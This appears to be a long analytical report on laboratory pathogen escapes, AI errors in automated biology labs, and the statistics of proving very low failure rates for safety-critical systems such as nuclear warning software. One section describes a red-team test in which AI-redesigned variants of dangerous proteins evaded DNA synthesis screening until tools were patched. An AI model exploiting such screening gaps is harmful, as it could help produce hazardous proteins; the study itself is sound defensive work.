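On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 68 people. The failed safeguard was probably an air filter. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme who heard the story second-hand, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that a worker removed a clogged exhaust filter and left a note about it. Nobody copied the note into the logbook, and the next shift started the machines. Someone noticed the missing filter a few hours later, but nobody warned the city. The evidence that the spores came from the facility is stronger. Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed in 1994 that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of it.

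In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease broke out on farms near Pirbright, in southern England, where a research institute and the vaccine company Merial shared a site and both worked with the virus. The disease rarely affects people but can ruin livestock farmers. Government investigators concluded that the virus had most likely leaked from the drains. Waste water was treated first inside the buildings and finally at another point on the site, and the old pipes connecting the two places were damaged. Heavy rain probably brought contaminated water to the surface, and builders' vehicles then carried contaminated mud past a farm. A separate review led by the biologist Brian Spratt found that the institute, the company and the government had discussed replacing the pipes for years without finding the money.

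The third escape came from a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, which used expired disinfectant to treat its waste gas in July and August 2019. The gas still contained live *Brucella*, bacteria that cause a long fever, and the wind carried them over a nearby veterinary institute. Nobody reported a problem until November, when people at the institute tested positive. The city's health authorities eventually counted more than 10,000 infections.

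In all three cases, the equipment that treats what leaves the building failed, and people outside were harmed. Anthrax and brucellosis rarely pass from person to person, so Sverdlovsk and Lanzhou resembled the Bhopal gas leak more than the start of a pandemic. The same failures could have been far worse in a building that held a contagious human virus.

Simple software might have prevented two of these accidents. A missing filter changes the air pressure in a duct, and stock records show a disinfectant's expiry date, so neither check needs machine learning. The Pirbright leak was underground, where there were no sensors, but people already knew about the problem with the pipes. However, an AI system that managed a laboratory's supplies could cause an accident like the one in Lanzhou by misreading an expiry date, and the machinery would appear to run normally.

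### What the accident counts leave out

*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) is a review of accidents reported in journals and the news. It covers 309 people who caught an infection in a laboratory, eight of whom died, and 16 pathogen escapes. Chatham House (2023), which took part in the work, describes it as the first review of all publicly available information on such accidents worldwide.

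The figure of 309 understates the total harm. Lanzhou alone produced more than 30 times as many infections, and the count cannot include most of those victims, who did not work in the factory. An infection rate can't be calculated from it either, because nobody knows how many people handled pathogens in those years or for how long. The planners of a new animal-disease laboratory in Kansas had to estimate their risk with models for much the same reason.

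*Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, a later review by Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, found 712 human cases from 2000 to 2024. That is more than twice the first review's count, over a period only three years longer. Accidents may have become more common after 2021, but it seems more likely that most of the increase came from a wider search, which found cases the first review missed.

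Both reviews could count only published accidents. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* notes that every existing list is incomplete, partly because the underlying case studies rely on people reporting their own accidents. Those people may fear for their jobs or their laboratory's licence. American laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must report releases to a federal programme, which has typically received around 200 reports a year. Most of those incidents stayed inside the laboratory and infected no one, so they would rarely appear in a journal. Other laboratories could learn the most from these near misses. *Investment in biosafety and biosecurity (2023)*, a commentary in the same journal as the Blacksell review, calls for systematic reporting of accidents.

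The causes are even less certain than the counts. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites Blacksell and colleagues for the finding that 69.3 per cent of events involved procedural errors by staff. The 309 that it describes as incidents are infected people, which affects what the percentage means. About half of them had the same type of *Salmonella*, mostly from a few American outbreaks linked to teaching and clinical laboratories. A percentage based on infected people may therefore describe students more than specialists who work in sealed suits.

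There is stronger evidence that escapes can reach the public. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) counts 70 reported leaks that led to outbreaks outside the laboratory. One of its main cases is the influenza virus that reappeared in China and the Soviet Union in 1977 and spread around the world. The virus was almost identical to strains from the 1950s, which is hard to explain if it had been circulating and mutating for 20 years. Many virologists suspect a laboratory accident or a failed vaccine trial, but no one has identified the source.

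No published account describes AI causing a serious accident in a biological laboratory. This is only weakly reassuring, because few laboratories let AI control physical work and those that do have not done so for long. Existing reports might also miss AI's role in an accident. If a technician followed a wrong instruction from a chatbot, the investigator would probably record a procedural error and might never ask where the instruction came from.

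### Tests of laboratory-safety knowledge

Since there are no AI accidents to count, researchers have tested whether models recognise hazards. The best-known test is LabSafety Bench, which Yujun Zhou and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. It has 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 descriptions of laboratory situations, with more than 3,000 open-ended tasks based on them. The best of the 19 models tested answered over 80 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but no model scored above 70 per cent when it had to identify the hazards in a situation without a list of answers.

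The models in that test are now old, and the situations were mostly written descriptions. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a more realistic set-up. The researchers put cameras on a robot's head, body and wrists and recorded 164 tasks at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood. More than 30 models had to identify the hazards in the images, explain them and plan what the robot should do. In the worst situations, the correct plan was to refuse the task.

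| Measure | People | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 92.0 | 76.4 | 77.1 |
| Overall safety score on open-ended tasks | 87.3 | 53.7 | 52.6 |
| Plans that passed | 85.4 | 50.0 | 42.1 |
| Correct risk level in the more dangerous situations | 94.5 | 67.1 | 77.1 |

People scored about five points lower on the open-ended tasks than on the multiple-choice questions, while GPT-5.2 scored about 23 points lower, so the open format alone does not explain the models' poor results. A model can correctly answer that two chemicals must not be mixed and still fail to identify both bottles in a picture. GPT-5.2 misjudged the risk level in about a third of the more dangerous situations, and nearly all of those errors seem to have been underestimates. It also raised many false alarms, since more than half of the unsafe factors it listed were not on the experts' list.

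These numbers have limits. Sun and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to write some of the tasks, which could have raised or lowered that model's scores. No robot carried out the plans, and the scenes came from general laboratories rather than high-containment ones. Models released since March 2026 may do better.

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, raises a more basic objection to this kind of test: laboratory safety depends on several imperfect checks, so a test should measure how much safer a person becomes with AI's help. In Radpour's hypothetical example, a researcher notices 80 per cent of hazards and an AI system independently notices 70 per cent, so together they miss only 6 per cent (0.2 × 0.3). A tired researcher who notices half the hazards would miss 15 per cent with the same system, down from 50 per cent alone.

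This is a good argument for having AI check for hazards alongside the researcher, even if it makes her somewhat less careful. In the first example, the two together would do worse than the researcher alone only if she missed more than two-thirds of the hazards that the AI failed to mention. That could happen if the AI misses mainly the difficult ones. The calculation also assumes that she acts on every correct warning, which is doubtful if more than half of the warnings are false, as in the robot test. Radpour acknowledges that people may defer to AI or ignore it, and regards shared errors as the most dangerous case.

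The argument is weaker for an AI system that makes the plan itself. If a robot carries out the plan without anyone checking it, the AI no longer provides a second check.

### Models that run experiments

The OpenAI and Ginkgo trial is the best public source on how often a model makes mistakes when it directs a biology laboratory. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that over six months the model designed 480 plates, each with 384 small wells. The plates tested 29,527 different recipes for making a protein without living cells. With the best recipe, the protein cost 40 per cent less than the previous record.

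A program checked every design before the robots ran it and rejected any that used unavailable ingredients, forbidden volumes or too few repeats. The team generated twice as many designs as it needed because some failed this check. Some of the extra designs may have been valid, so fewer than half may have failed.

Two flawed plates got through, an error rate of about 0.4 per cent:

- In the first, the model changed a required volume to make room for more ingredients, and the wells received too much liquid. The team then added a rule to prevent this.
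- In the second, the model wrote code that converted between two units of volume incorrectly. Every well received only two sugars and made no protein.

Smith and colleagues discuss both errors under the heading of hallucination, but the second was an ordinary software bug. They found both only after the robots had run the plates. Nothing dangerous happened, because a failed mixture of this kind only wastes materials. In work with a pathogen, finding the mistake afterwards might be too late.

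There may have been more than two flawed plates. A plate that makes no protein is easy to spot, but one with a slightly wrong recipe would look like a disappointing experiment. The control samples on the plates can reveal a faulty instrument or a bad batch of ingredients, but not that the model specified the wrong recipe by mistake.

The trial does not give a rate of human intervention, and people did more than load the machines. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions that controlled the robots. When the first results varied too much between identical wells, they changed several stock solutions and tested them by hand. They later redesigned the DNA template and improved the cell extract. The model deserves some credit, since its notes had pointed out the variation. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the trial's limitations significant.

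In the early rounds, a second language model reviewed the first one's designs, scoring each in the role of a senior scientist. Some of the best recipes came from designs with low scores, and the results continued to improve after the team stopped using the reviewer. It was judging scientific promise rather than safety, so it might still be useful for finding mistakes, but this trial offers no evidence that it is.

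Automated laboratories can also misread their results. In 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their A-Lab, which makes inorganic materials, had produced 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days. Josh Leeman and colleagues re-examined the data in 2024 and concluded that none of the compounds was new. They blamed much of the error on the software that identified the products from X-ray measurements. In a biology laboratory, the same kind of mistake could make a harmful sample appear harmless.

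Better checks during a run can reduce the problem. Jacob Rapp, Bennett Bremer and Philip Romero (2024) built SAMPLE, an automated system that designs and tests enzymes. It checks whether the DNA has assembled correctly and whether the enzyme's activity follows a believable curve, and sets aside doubtful results. Because these checks measure the sample itself, they can catch errors that a review of the written plan would miss.

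### Predicted and actual function of designed proteins

A robot can carry out a design perfectly and still make something that behaves differently from what the model predicted. Success rates vary widely. In 2023 Ali Madani and colleagues reported that about 73 per cent of the artificial enzymes they tested from their ProGen model worked, all from a well-studied group with many natural examples to learn from. Sean Johnson and colleagues (2024) tested more than 500 natural and computer-generated enzymes, and only 19 per cent of those in the first round were active. Filtering the designs with software improved the success rate by 50 to 150 per cent in later rounds. Whole genomes are harder still, and only about 5 per cent of the viral genomes that researchers wrote with Evo produced working viruses.

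The OpenAI and Ginkgo trial produced a similar result on a smaller scale. The team had tuned its recipes for a single fluorescent protein, so trying one of them on 12 other proteins was an ordinary case of distribution shift. The standard laboratory test detected only six of the 12, although a more sensitive test detected nine.

These success rates do not measure safety, because a dangerous design would work as intended and also have some other, harmful effect. Researchers usually test whether a protein performs its intended function and seldom look for other functions, since the number of things a protein might do has no obvious limit. No study reports how often AI-designed proteins turn out to be unexpectedly harmful. The rate is probably very low, because a random change is much more likely to break a protein than to give it a new and dangerous ability.

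Biological engineering carries some risk of accidentally making a virus more dangerous. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to make a virus that would sterilise mice reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed even some vaccinated mice. They did not use AI, and they had good reasons to expect a different result. Some of the viruses designed with the AI model Evo also outgrew the natural virus they were modelled on. This was harmless because these viruses infect only bacteria, but the same surprise in an animal virus would be serious.

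### A test of DNA screening

Synthesis screening could catch a harmful design before anyone makes it, even if the customer doesn't know it is harmful. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested how well screening detects dangerous proteins redesigned with AI. They used openly available design software to create over 75,000 altered versions of known dangerous proteins and ran the sequences through four screening systems. The group included developers of screening tools and people from companies that sell synthetic DNA. They worked entirely on computers and did not make any of the proteins.

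The systems recognised the natural proteins reliably but missed thousands of the altered ones, and some missed many more than others. Developers then updated their software. In the second test, the systems caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous sequences, according to GlobalSpec, an engineering trade site.

The 97 per cent detection rate applies only to designs that other software judged most likely to keep their original function. The tools missed a larger share of the rest. This may be reasonable, since most of those proteins would probably not work and a system that flags everything would be useless. But the ranking is a prediction, and the experiments with enzymes show how often such predictions are wrong, so some of the missed 3 per cent may be harmless and some low-ranked designs may work.

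The remaining 3 per cent applies to sequences that the researchers built to be difficult, so it also isn't the chance that a dangerous order will get through. Hardly any real customers order anything similar, and some suppliers do not screen at all.

The test is less informative about accidents. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier report from the same project, mentions both accidental and intentional production of hazardous proteins, but all the test sequences were variations on proteins that experts already knew to be dangerous. An accidental hazard might not resemble anything in the database, and the test does not measure how often screening would catch one.

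The repair may still be the most encouraging result in this field, since developers found a weakness in a safeguard and reduced it before any known harm. They could do this because they had a list of dangerous proteins to build a test from, but nobody has a similar list of unintentional mistakes.

### Why misuse trials measure something else

AI companies and governments have spent far more effort studying whether models could help someone make a biological weapon than whether they could malfunction. In a typical trial, one group of volunteers attempts laboratory tasks with a model and another group attempts them without it. The difference between the groups' success rates is called uplift. Uplift is a sensible measure of how much a model helps a malicious user, but it can be low when the risk of malfunction is high.

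If a model gives wrong instructions one time in 20, volunteers in a misuse trial will fail more often, which makes the model look safer. The same errors are a hazard in a hospital laboratory that trusts the model. A model that refuses every question about pathogens would also do very well in a misuse trial, but it could still mix up two tubes in a laboratory.

Misuse trials often use novices with no supervisor or safety officer to stop them, while laboratory accidents happen among trained staff who have both. To measure malfunction, researchers would have to give professionals normal work with an AI model, count its wrong instructions and record how many the staff caught. Transcripts of misuse trials might provide some of this data with little extra work, because they already contain the model's mistakes and the users' reactions.

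### A mislabelled sample, step by step

An invented example shows how an error might pass through an automated laboratory. Suppose a high-containment laboratory kills a virus with a chemical and sends the remains to an ordinary laboratory for study. A robot is supposed to treat some of the tubes in a rack and leave the virus in the others alive for comparison. An AI system uses a camera to determine which way the rack is facing and gets it wrong, so its record of the tubes' positions is reversed from then on.

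| Step | How the error gets through | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Loading | The software records each tube in the wrong position | A scan of the code on every tube |
| Treatment | The robot treats the right number of tubes, but they are the wrong ones | A second scan just before treatment |
| Test for live virus | The robot picks tubes by position, so it tests those it really did treat | A test of tubes chosen by their printed labels |
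| Release | A technician collects the tubes by label and sees on the screen that they passed | A fresh test of the tubes in her hand |
| Ordinary laboratory | Staff open live virus with lighter protection | Safety cabinets and gloves, which reduce exposure but don't reveal the error |

The test for live virus relies on the same backwards record as the treatment, so it is a weaker safeguard than it looks. This is a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail together because they share a weakness. The comparison tubes would not help either, because the robot would look for them in the wrong place, find live virus in the tubes there and report that everything was as expected.

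The technician's approval adds little protection, because live and dead virus look the same in a tube and she can tell them apart only by the software's record. A scanner at the first step would help more than her approval at the fourth, provided it scans each tube rather than the rack.

Laboratory accidents can spread disease without AI being involved. Investigators traced the 2004 SARS infections at a Beijing laboratory to virus that staff had treated and believed was dead. Staff had moved it to a less protected room without confirming that the treatment had worked. One of the infected workers passed the disease to her mother, who died.

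In the invented case, the robot killed the virus in the comparison tubes, so nothing would grow when someone later picked them out by label and tried to culture the virus. That would be one more clue. A technician who remembered the rack might wonder what had happened to the live virus, but an AI agent might record a bad batch and order another.

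## How much testing a rare failure requires

A laboratory worried that its robot might reverse a rack of tubes could test it on thousands of racks of coloured water and count the mistakes. If the robot made none, the laboratory could claim only that the error rate was probably below some limit, which depends on the number of racks tested. Showing a failure rate as low as nuclear systems need would take impractically many trials, and engineers have long argued about what could replace such trials.

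### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that the robot gets a rack wrong. If p is the same for every rack and one mistake does not affect the next, the chance of n correct racks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper limit, a tester looks for the value of p that would produce a clean record only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

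p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 3,000 racks without a mistake, the laboratory can claim an error rate below 0.1 per cent. Statisticians call this figure a 95 per cent upper bound, because a robot with a higher error rate would make at least one mistake in more than 95 per cent of 3,000-rack tests. The probability that the rate is below 0.1 per cent need not be 95 per cent, because it also depends on what the laboratory had reason to believe before the test.

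Failures raise the bound quickly. The 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 after one failure and about 6.3 after two. In the OpenAI and Ginkgo trial, two flawed plates out of 480 give an upper bound of 1.3 per cent, about three times the observed rate, even if no other plates were flawed.

The world has gone about 75 years without an accidental nuclear launch. If each year counts as one trial, the upper bound on the risk is 3 ÷ 75, or 4 per cent a year. The chance of going 75 years without a launch would be 47 per cent if the risk were 1 per cent a year, and 93 per cent if it were 0.1 per cent. The record is only about twice as likely under the lower risk, so it is weak evidence that the risk is 0.1 per cent rather than 1 per cent.

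Counting each nuclear-armed state separately gives roughly 500 state-years and a bound of 0.6 per cent a year per state, but with nine such states, the bound for the whole world is still about 5 per cent. Both calculations also assume a constant rate, although forces, procedures and political tensions have changed since 1950. A warning system that received its first AI model last month has hardly any record of its own.

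Suppose a government wants to show that a system has less than a one in 10 million chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, a threshold taken from formal accident analysis. The government would need 30 million system-years without a failure, which would take a thousand identical installations 30,000 years.

Software can be tested faster than events occur in real life. If a warning system judged 4,000 events a year, roughly the rate of NORAD's routine display conferences in early 1980, the same threshold would require about 120 billion correct judgements. A thousand computers that each judged ten simulated events a second could finish in under five months. It is harder to know whether simulated events would be good evidence about real ones.

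### Why longer testing does not solve it

Aircraft engineers faced this problem before AI developers did. Civil aviation rules called for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight, and by the early 1990s manufacturers were giving software control of more of the aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculated how long it would take to check such a requirement. If a system had a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, a single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, which is too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

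Engineers had hoped to shorten testing by repairing each fault as it appeared and extrapolating from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six experimental programs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last fault that needed to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why further testing brings smaller gains. Faults that cause frequent errors show up early, so the ones that remain cause errors rarely. In the paper's data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The paper also cites a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once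 in 5,000 years of running.

Another hope was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version is wrong once in a million runs and they fail independently, two will be wrong together only about three times in a trillion runs. But testers can't show that the versions fail independently without almost as much testing as they hoped to avoid. Butler and Finelli imagined three versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours, with two of them failing together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. A tester who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

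An experiment had already contradicted this assumption. John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave a million inputs to 27 versions of one program and found far more joint failures than would occur if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that causes one version to fail is more likely to cause another to fail. AI models from different companies probably share hard inputs too, since their developers train them on much of the same text.

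Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs infrequently but that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the wait for the first failure in their example falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. They dismissed the exception as irrelevant to flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second. It is more relevant to software that screens DNA orders, because a company may receive a few thousand orders a day but can test the program on millions.

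Each test still needs a known right answer, and Butler and Finelli warned that working it out often takes longer than running the test. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheap computing had made very long tests possible, but thought the doubt now lay in the software that produces the test inputs and the method used to mark the answers. If a simulator leaves out a type of sensor fault, none of the 120 billion events will include it.

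They also denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can prove, although others had credited them with limits such as one failure in 10,000 uses. The limit depends on the system and the evidence. British nuclear-power guidelines from 1993 did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software was more reliable than one failure in 10,000 uses. By 2011, the plans for a new British reactor required a protection system that would fail no more than once in a billion uses.

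Engineers broadly accept the arithmetic but disagree about what other evidence can add. Bishop agrees in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that the bound from prior testing is not low enough for software like avionics. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

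### How much prior evidence can save

The rule of three assumes that testers know nothing about a system except its test results, but they usually know more. They may have reviewed the design, proved parts of it correct, or watched an earlier version work for years. Bayesian statistics lets them state this knowledge as a probability, called a prior, and update it with the results. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that if assessors already have fairly high confidence in a driverless car, this method could reduce the road testing to a feasible amount.

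A test with no failures contains little information, so the estimated failure rate depends largely on prior assumptions. Littlewood and Strigini showed this with a formula that assumes the observer starts with a particular form of ignorance about the failure rate. Under that assumption, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours with probability t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t), so it has an even chance of lasting as long again. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that it will last another million is about 0.1 per cent.

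They then asked what chance of lasting a million hours an observer would have to give the system before the thousand-hour test in order to give it an even chance afterwards. In their most favourable example, the answer was 46 per cent, so the test added four percentage points.

Choosing an exact prior is also hard to justify. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that with few or no failures, the extra assumptions risk "dangerously unsound reasoning". *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a more cautious method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as 80 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below a target. The method then finds the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with this belief would give.

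Suppose that an assessor wants to be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. Before testing, she has some confidence, θ, that it meets a stricter target of once in 10,000. In the worst case, a system that meets the stricter target only just meets it, and one that misses it fails just over once in 1,000 uses, which makes the two hard to tell apart. After n clean trials, her confidence is:

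θ × 0.9999ⁿ ÷ [θ × 0.9999ⁿ + (1 − θ) × 0.999ⁿ]

The table shows how many clean trials she needs to reach 95 per cent. For comparison, the rule of three requires 3,000.

| Confidence in the stricter target before testing | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,730 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

A sceptic needs almost twice as many trials as the rule of three requires, while someone already 95 per cent confident needs none. For a laboratory robot, running 830 trials instead of 3,000 could save weeks of work. But for a limit of one in 10 million a year, with a target ten times stricter, every figure in the table is 10,000 times larger. An assessor who was 90 per cent confident before testing would still need 8.3 million clean system-years. At that limit, prior evidence can make the test feasible only if it is almost strong enough to make the test unnecessary.

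Such strong evidence is hard to find for an AI model. Assessors can sometimes argue that a small conventional program has no faults, perhaps with the help of a mathematical proof. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) does not assume this of AI, because AI systems do fail in operation, and it adapts the method to allow for observed failures.

A developer's good record is weaker evidence than it may seem. Littlewood and Strigini estimate that after n successes in a row, and with no other information, the next project has a (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2) chance of success. After ten successes, the eleventh project still has a one in 12 chance of failing. No one has fielded ten AI systems for nuclear warning and observed them during a crisis.

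### When clean tests count for less

These calculations assume that each trial adds new information. A developer might test a warning model on 3,000 simulated attacks by making 100 small changes to each of 30 scenarios. If the changes hardly matter, the developer has closer to 30 trials, and the upper bound is 10 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

Failures can also come in clusters, for instance when an aircraft flies into a long stretch of bad weather. Salako and Zhao found that if an assessor doubts that trials are independent and starts with too little confidence, a long record without failures can eventually lower her confidence, because an unreliable system whose failures cluster can also have long periods without failures. In some cases, a record with a few failures justifies more confidence than a perfect one, presumably because isolated failures are a sign that the system does not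 fail in clusters.

Trials must also resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini describe a program's reliability as specific to the environment it runs in, and they knew of no way to convert a result from one environment to another. No data exist from a nuclear attack. A peacetime record is a poor substitute, because a program that always reported "no attack" would have a perfect record.

This is why testers have to count false alarms and missed attacks separately. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) found that when records show only that a driverless car's software failed, and not which kind of error it made, assessors could reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even if they tried to use the data cautiously. Sometimes the type of error is hard to establish. If a safety monitor makes the car brake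 and no crash follows, no one can be certain whether the car would have crashed otherwise. Similarly, a laboratory that destroys every sample its software marks as suspicious will never learn how many were harmless.

Each update also restarts the count. If 1,000 installations used the same model for three months before its developer replaced it, they would gather only 250 system-years. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1.2 per cent a year per system. Even a repair can add a fault. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that some large programs reach a stage where another repair is as likely to make them worse as better.

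Discarding all the old evidence may be too strict if assessors have good reason to think that the new version is no worse. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much old evidence counts, using the example of a driverless car that has worked without failure in winter. If an assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous, a thousand failure-free winter trials could replace only about 120 summer ones. After 200 failure-free summer trials, adding the thousand winter trials raised the assessor's confidence from 84 to 90 per cent, and further winter trials would add very little.

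The example keeps the car's software the same and changes only the season, leaving software updates for future work. A new language model is probably a much bigger change than a new season, since it can behave differently on any input. The method would still apply if assessors could justify 90 per cent confidence that the new model was no worse than the old one, but the developer's assurance would not be enough to justify it.

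An adversary can make a correct bound on the failure rate irrelevant. Suppose a classifier fails on one input in a billion. A tester who tried three million random inputs would almost certainly see no failures and could correctly claim a failure rate below one in a million, but an adversary who found one of the failing inputs could use it every time.

Some sampling methods need fewer runs because they concentrate on difficult cases, but they too depend on a realistic description of the conditions the system will face.

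### How the United States tests its nuclear forces

The main public source on American practice is US Strategic Command's *Guidelines for Nuclear Weapon System Operational Testing and Reporting*, an instruction numbered SI 526-01 and dated June 2020. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained it through a freedom of information request and posted it in 2025 with most of the text still secret. The instruction was still current in April 2023, when Air Force Global Strike Command's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) Operational Test and Evaluation (OT&E)* (2023) stated that its own rules were consistent with it. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026), by the institute's director, describes how the testing works and what it leaves out.

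The armed services first test a new weapon system enough to estimate its reliability and accuracy to a required precision. They then test it every year to see whether either has fallen by more than a set amount. Over the long term, the weapons they test should be a random sample of those deployed. A service that can't carry out enough tests must apply for a waiver and explain the risk. The number of tests and the required confidence are secret.

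When feasible, a flight test begins with an exercise version of the launch order, so that it tests the crew as well as the missile. Twice a year the Air Force also simulates a launch of Minuteman missiles, in which crews go through the procedure and turn their keys but no missile is launched. Other exercises check the radio links from command aircraft to the silos. The Air Force grades a link green if it works at least 99 per cent of the time and red if it works less than 96 per cent of the time.

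These tests suit physical weapons because missiles age differently, so a random sample can reveal a problem that affects some of them. But every copy of an AI model is the same, so running 100 copies on one input normally tests only that input. To learn more, testers have to sample the situations in which the model might be used, and the instruction's rules for choosing weapons don't help with that.

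The main reliability figure is the probability that a warhead detonates at its target under given conditions, excluding enemy action and the performance of crews and communications. To account for enemy action, planners multiply this figure by the chances that the weapon survives until launch and gets through defences. They do not include the chance that the crew receives a valid order and carries it out. Each service measures that by its own method, to look for weaknesses and trends.

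Hayes gives an invented example in which a missile is 90 per cent reliable and its crew has an 85 per cent chance of receiving the order and acting on it. If the two are independent, the weapon works when ordered only 76.5 per cent of the time. He argues that official figures may therefore make leaders overconfident and more willing to use nuclear weapons. The gap in the calculation seems real, but the effect on leaders is speculative because it is unclear whether any president has relied on these figures.

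The communications figures may also be a poor guide to wartime performance. Hayes cites the physicist Ashton Carter, later defence secretary, who argued in 1987 that a single probability couldn't usefully describe how the system would perform in a war. Satellites and ground stations would fail during an attack, batteries would run down, and some links might come back. Crews would also have to improvise, and peacetime tests can't fully reproduce this without undermining the procedures that prevent an unauthorised launch.

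None of the measures Hayes describes covers the ways an AI model can fail. He recommends adding measures of the model's false alarms and missed detections, its behaviour when someone manipulates the inputs, and the time people and software need to work together. He acknowledges that Strategic Command may have revised the instruction since 2020.

### Testing that a weapon does not act without an order

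The tests Hayes describes mainly serve the "always" half of the always/never rule, which requires that a weapon work when someone orders its use. This half is easier to test, because testers can send an order and see what happens, and because moderate reliability is useful. About 30 tests without a failure are enough to show that a missile works at least 90 per cent of the time, and planners can assign a second missile to an important target.

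A high score on these tests is no evidence that a weapon will stay inactive without a valid order. A launch system that fired on receiving any message would pass every simulated launch. The planners assume that a valid order exists, so their calculations don't address this danger either. Nuclear surety rules deal with unauthorised and accidental launches separately.

Testers could check the "never" half directly by sending the system expired codes, garbled messages and forged orders. If it rejected all 3,000 garbled messages in a test, they could claim that it accepts fewer than one in 1,000 garbled messages. That bound would not cover kinds of messages the testers had not thought of. NORAD's false alarms of June 1980, for example, came from messages meant only to test the lines. Years without an accident are also weak evidence, because most of them never produce the unusual conditions in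 which a system might act by mistake.

An AI model that helps assess warnings needs two kinds of test, one with simulated attacks and one with space launches, exercises, broken sensors and ordinary days. Developers have to run both on the same version of the model with the same alarm threshold. Otherwise they could report the detection rate from a sensitive setting and the false-alarm rate from a cautious one, and no system in use would achieve both.

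## Methods for finding failures that ordinary tests miss

Most tests of a reliable system reveal little, because the system handles nearly all of them easily. Engineers can learn more from the same number of tests by concentrating on conditions close to failure. Some methods estimate how often a system fails, while others only find examples of failure. Formal verification can prove that a particular failure is impossible, but like the other methods, it depends on a description of the world that may be wrong.

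### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare event by simulating conditions in which the event is common, then correcting for the difference. Suppose a warning system raises a false alarm when random sensor noise exceeds 4.753 standard deviations. If the noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), this happens about once in a million readings.

If a tester simulates ordinary noise n times and the true probability of a false alarm is p, about n × p of the simulations will produce false alarms. The typical error in the estimated probability, as a share of the true value, is about 1 ÷ √(n × p). Reducing that error to 10 per cent requires about 100 false alarms, which takes about 100 million simulations if p is one in a million.

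The tester could instead draw the noise from a bell curve centred on the threshold, so that about half the simulations produce a false alarm. Each false alarm then counts for much less than one, because the test made it far more likely than it would be in use. Its weight is the probability density of that noise level in ordinary use divided by its density in the test. For two bell curves of the same width, a noise level x has the weight:

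w(x) = exp(4.753² ÷ 2 − 4.753 × x)

| Noise level (standard deviations) | False alarm? | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | No | Counts as zero |
| Just above 4.753 | Yes | 1 in 80,000 |
| 5.0 | Yes | 1 in 260,000 |
| 5.5 | Yes | 1 in 2.8 million |
| 6.0 | Yes | 1 in 30 million |

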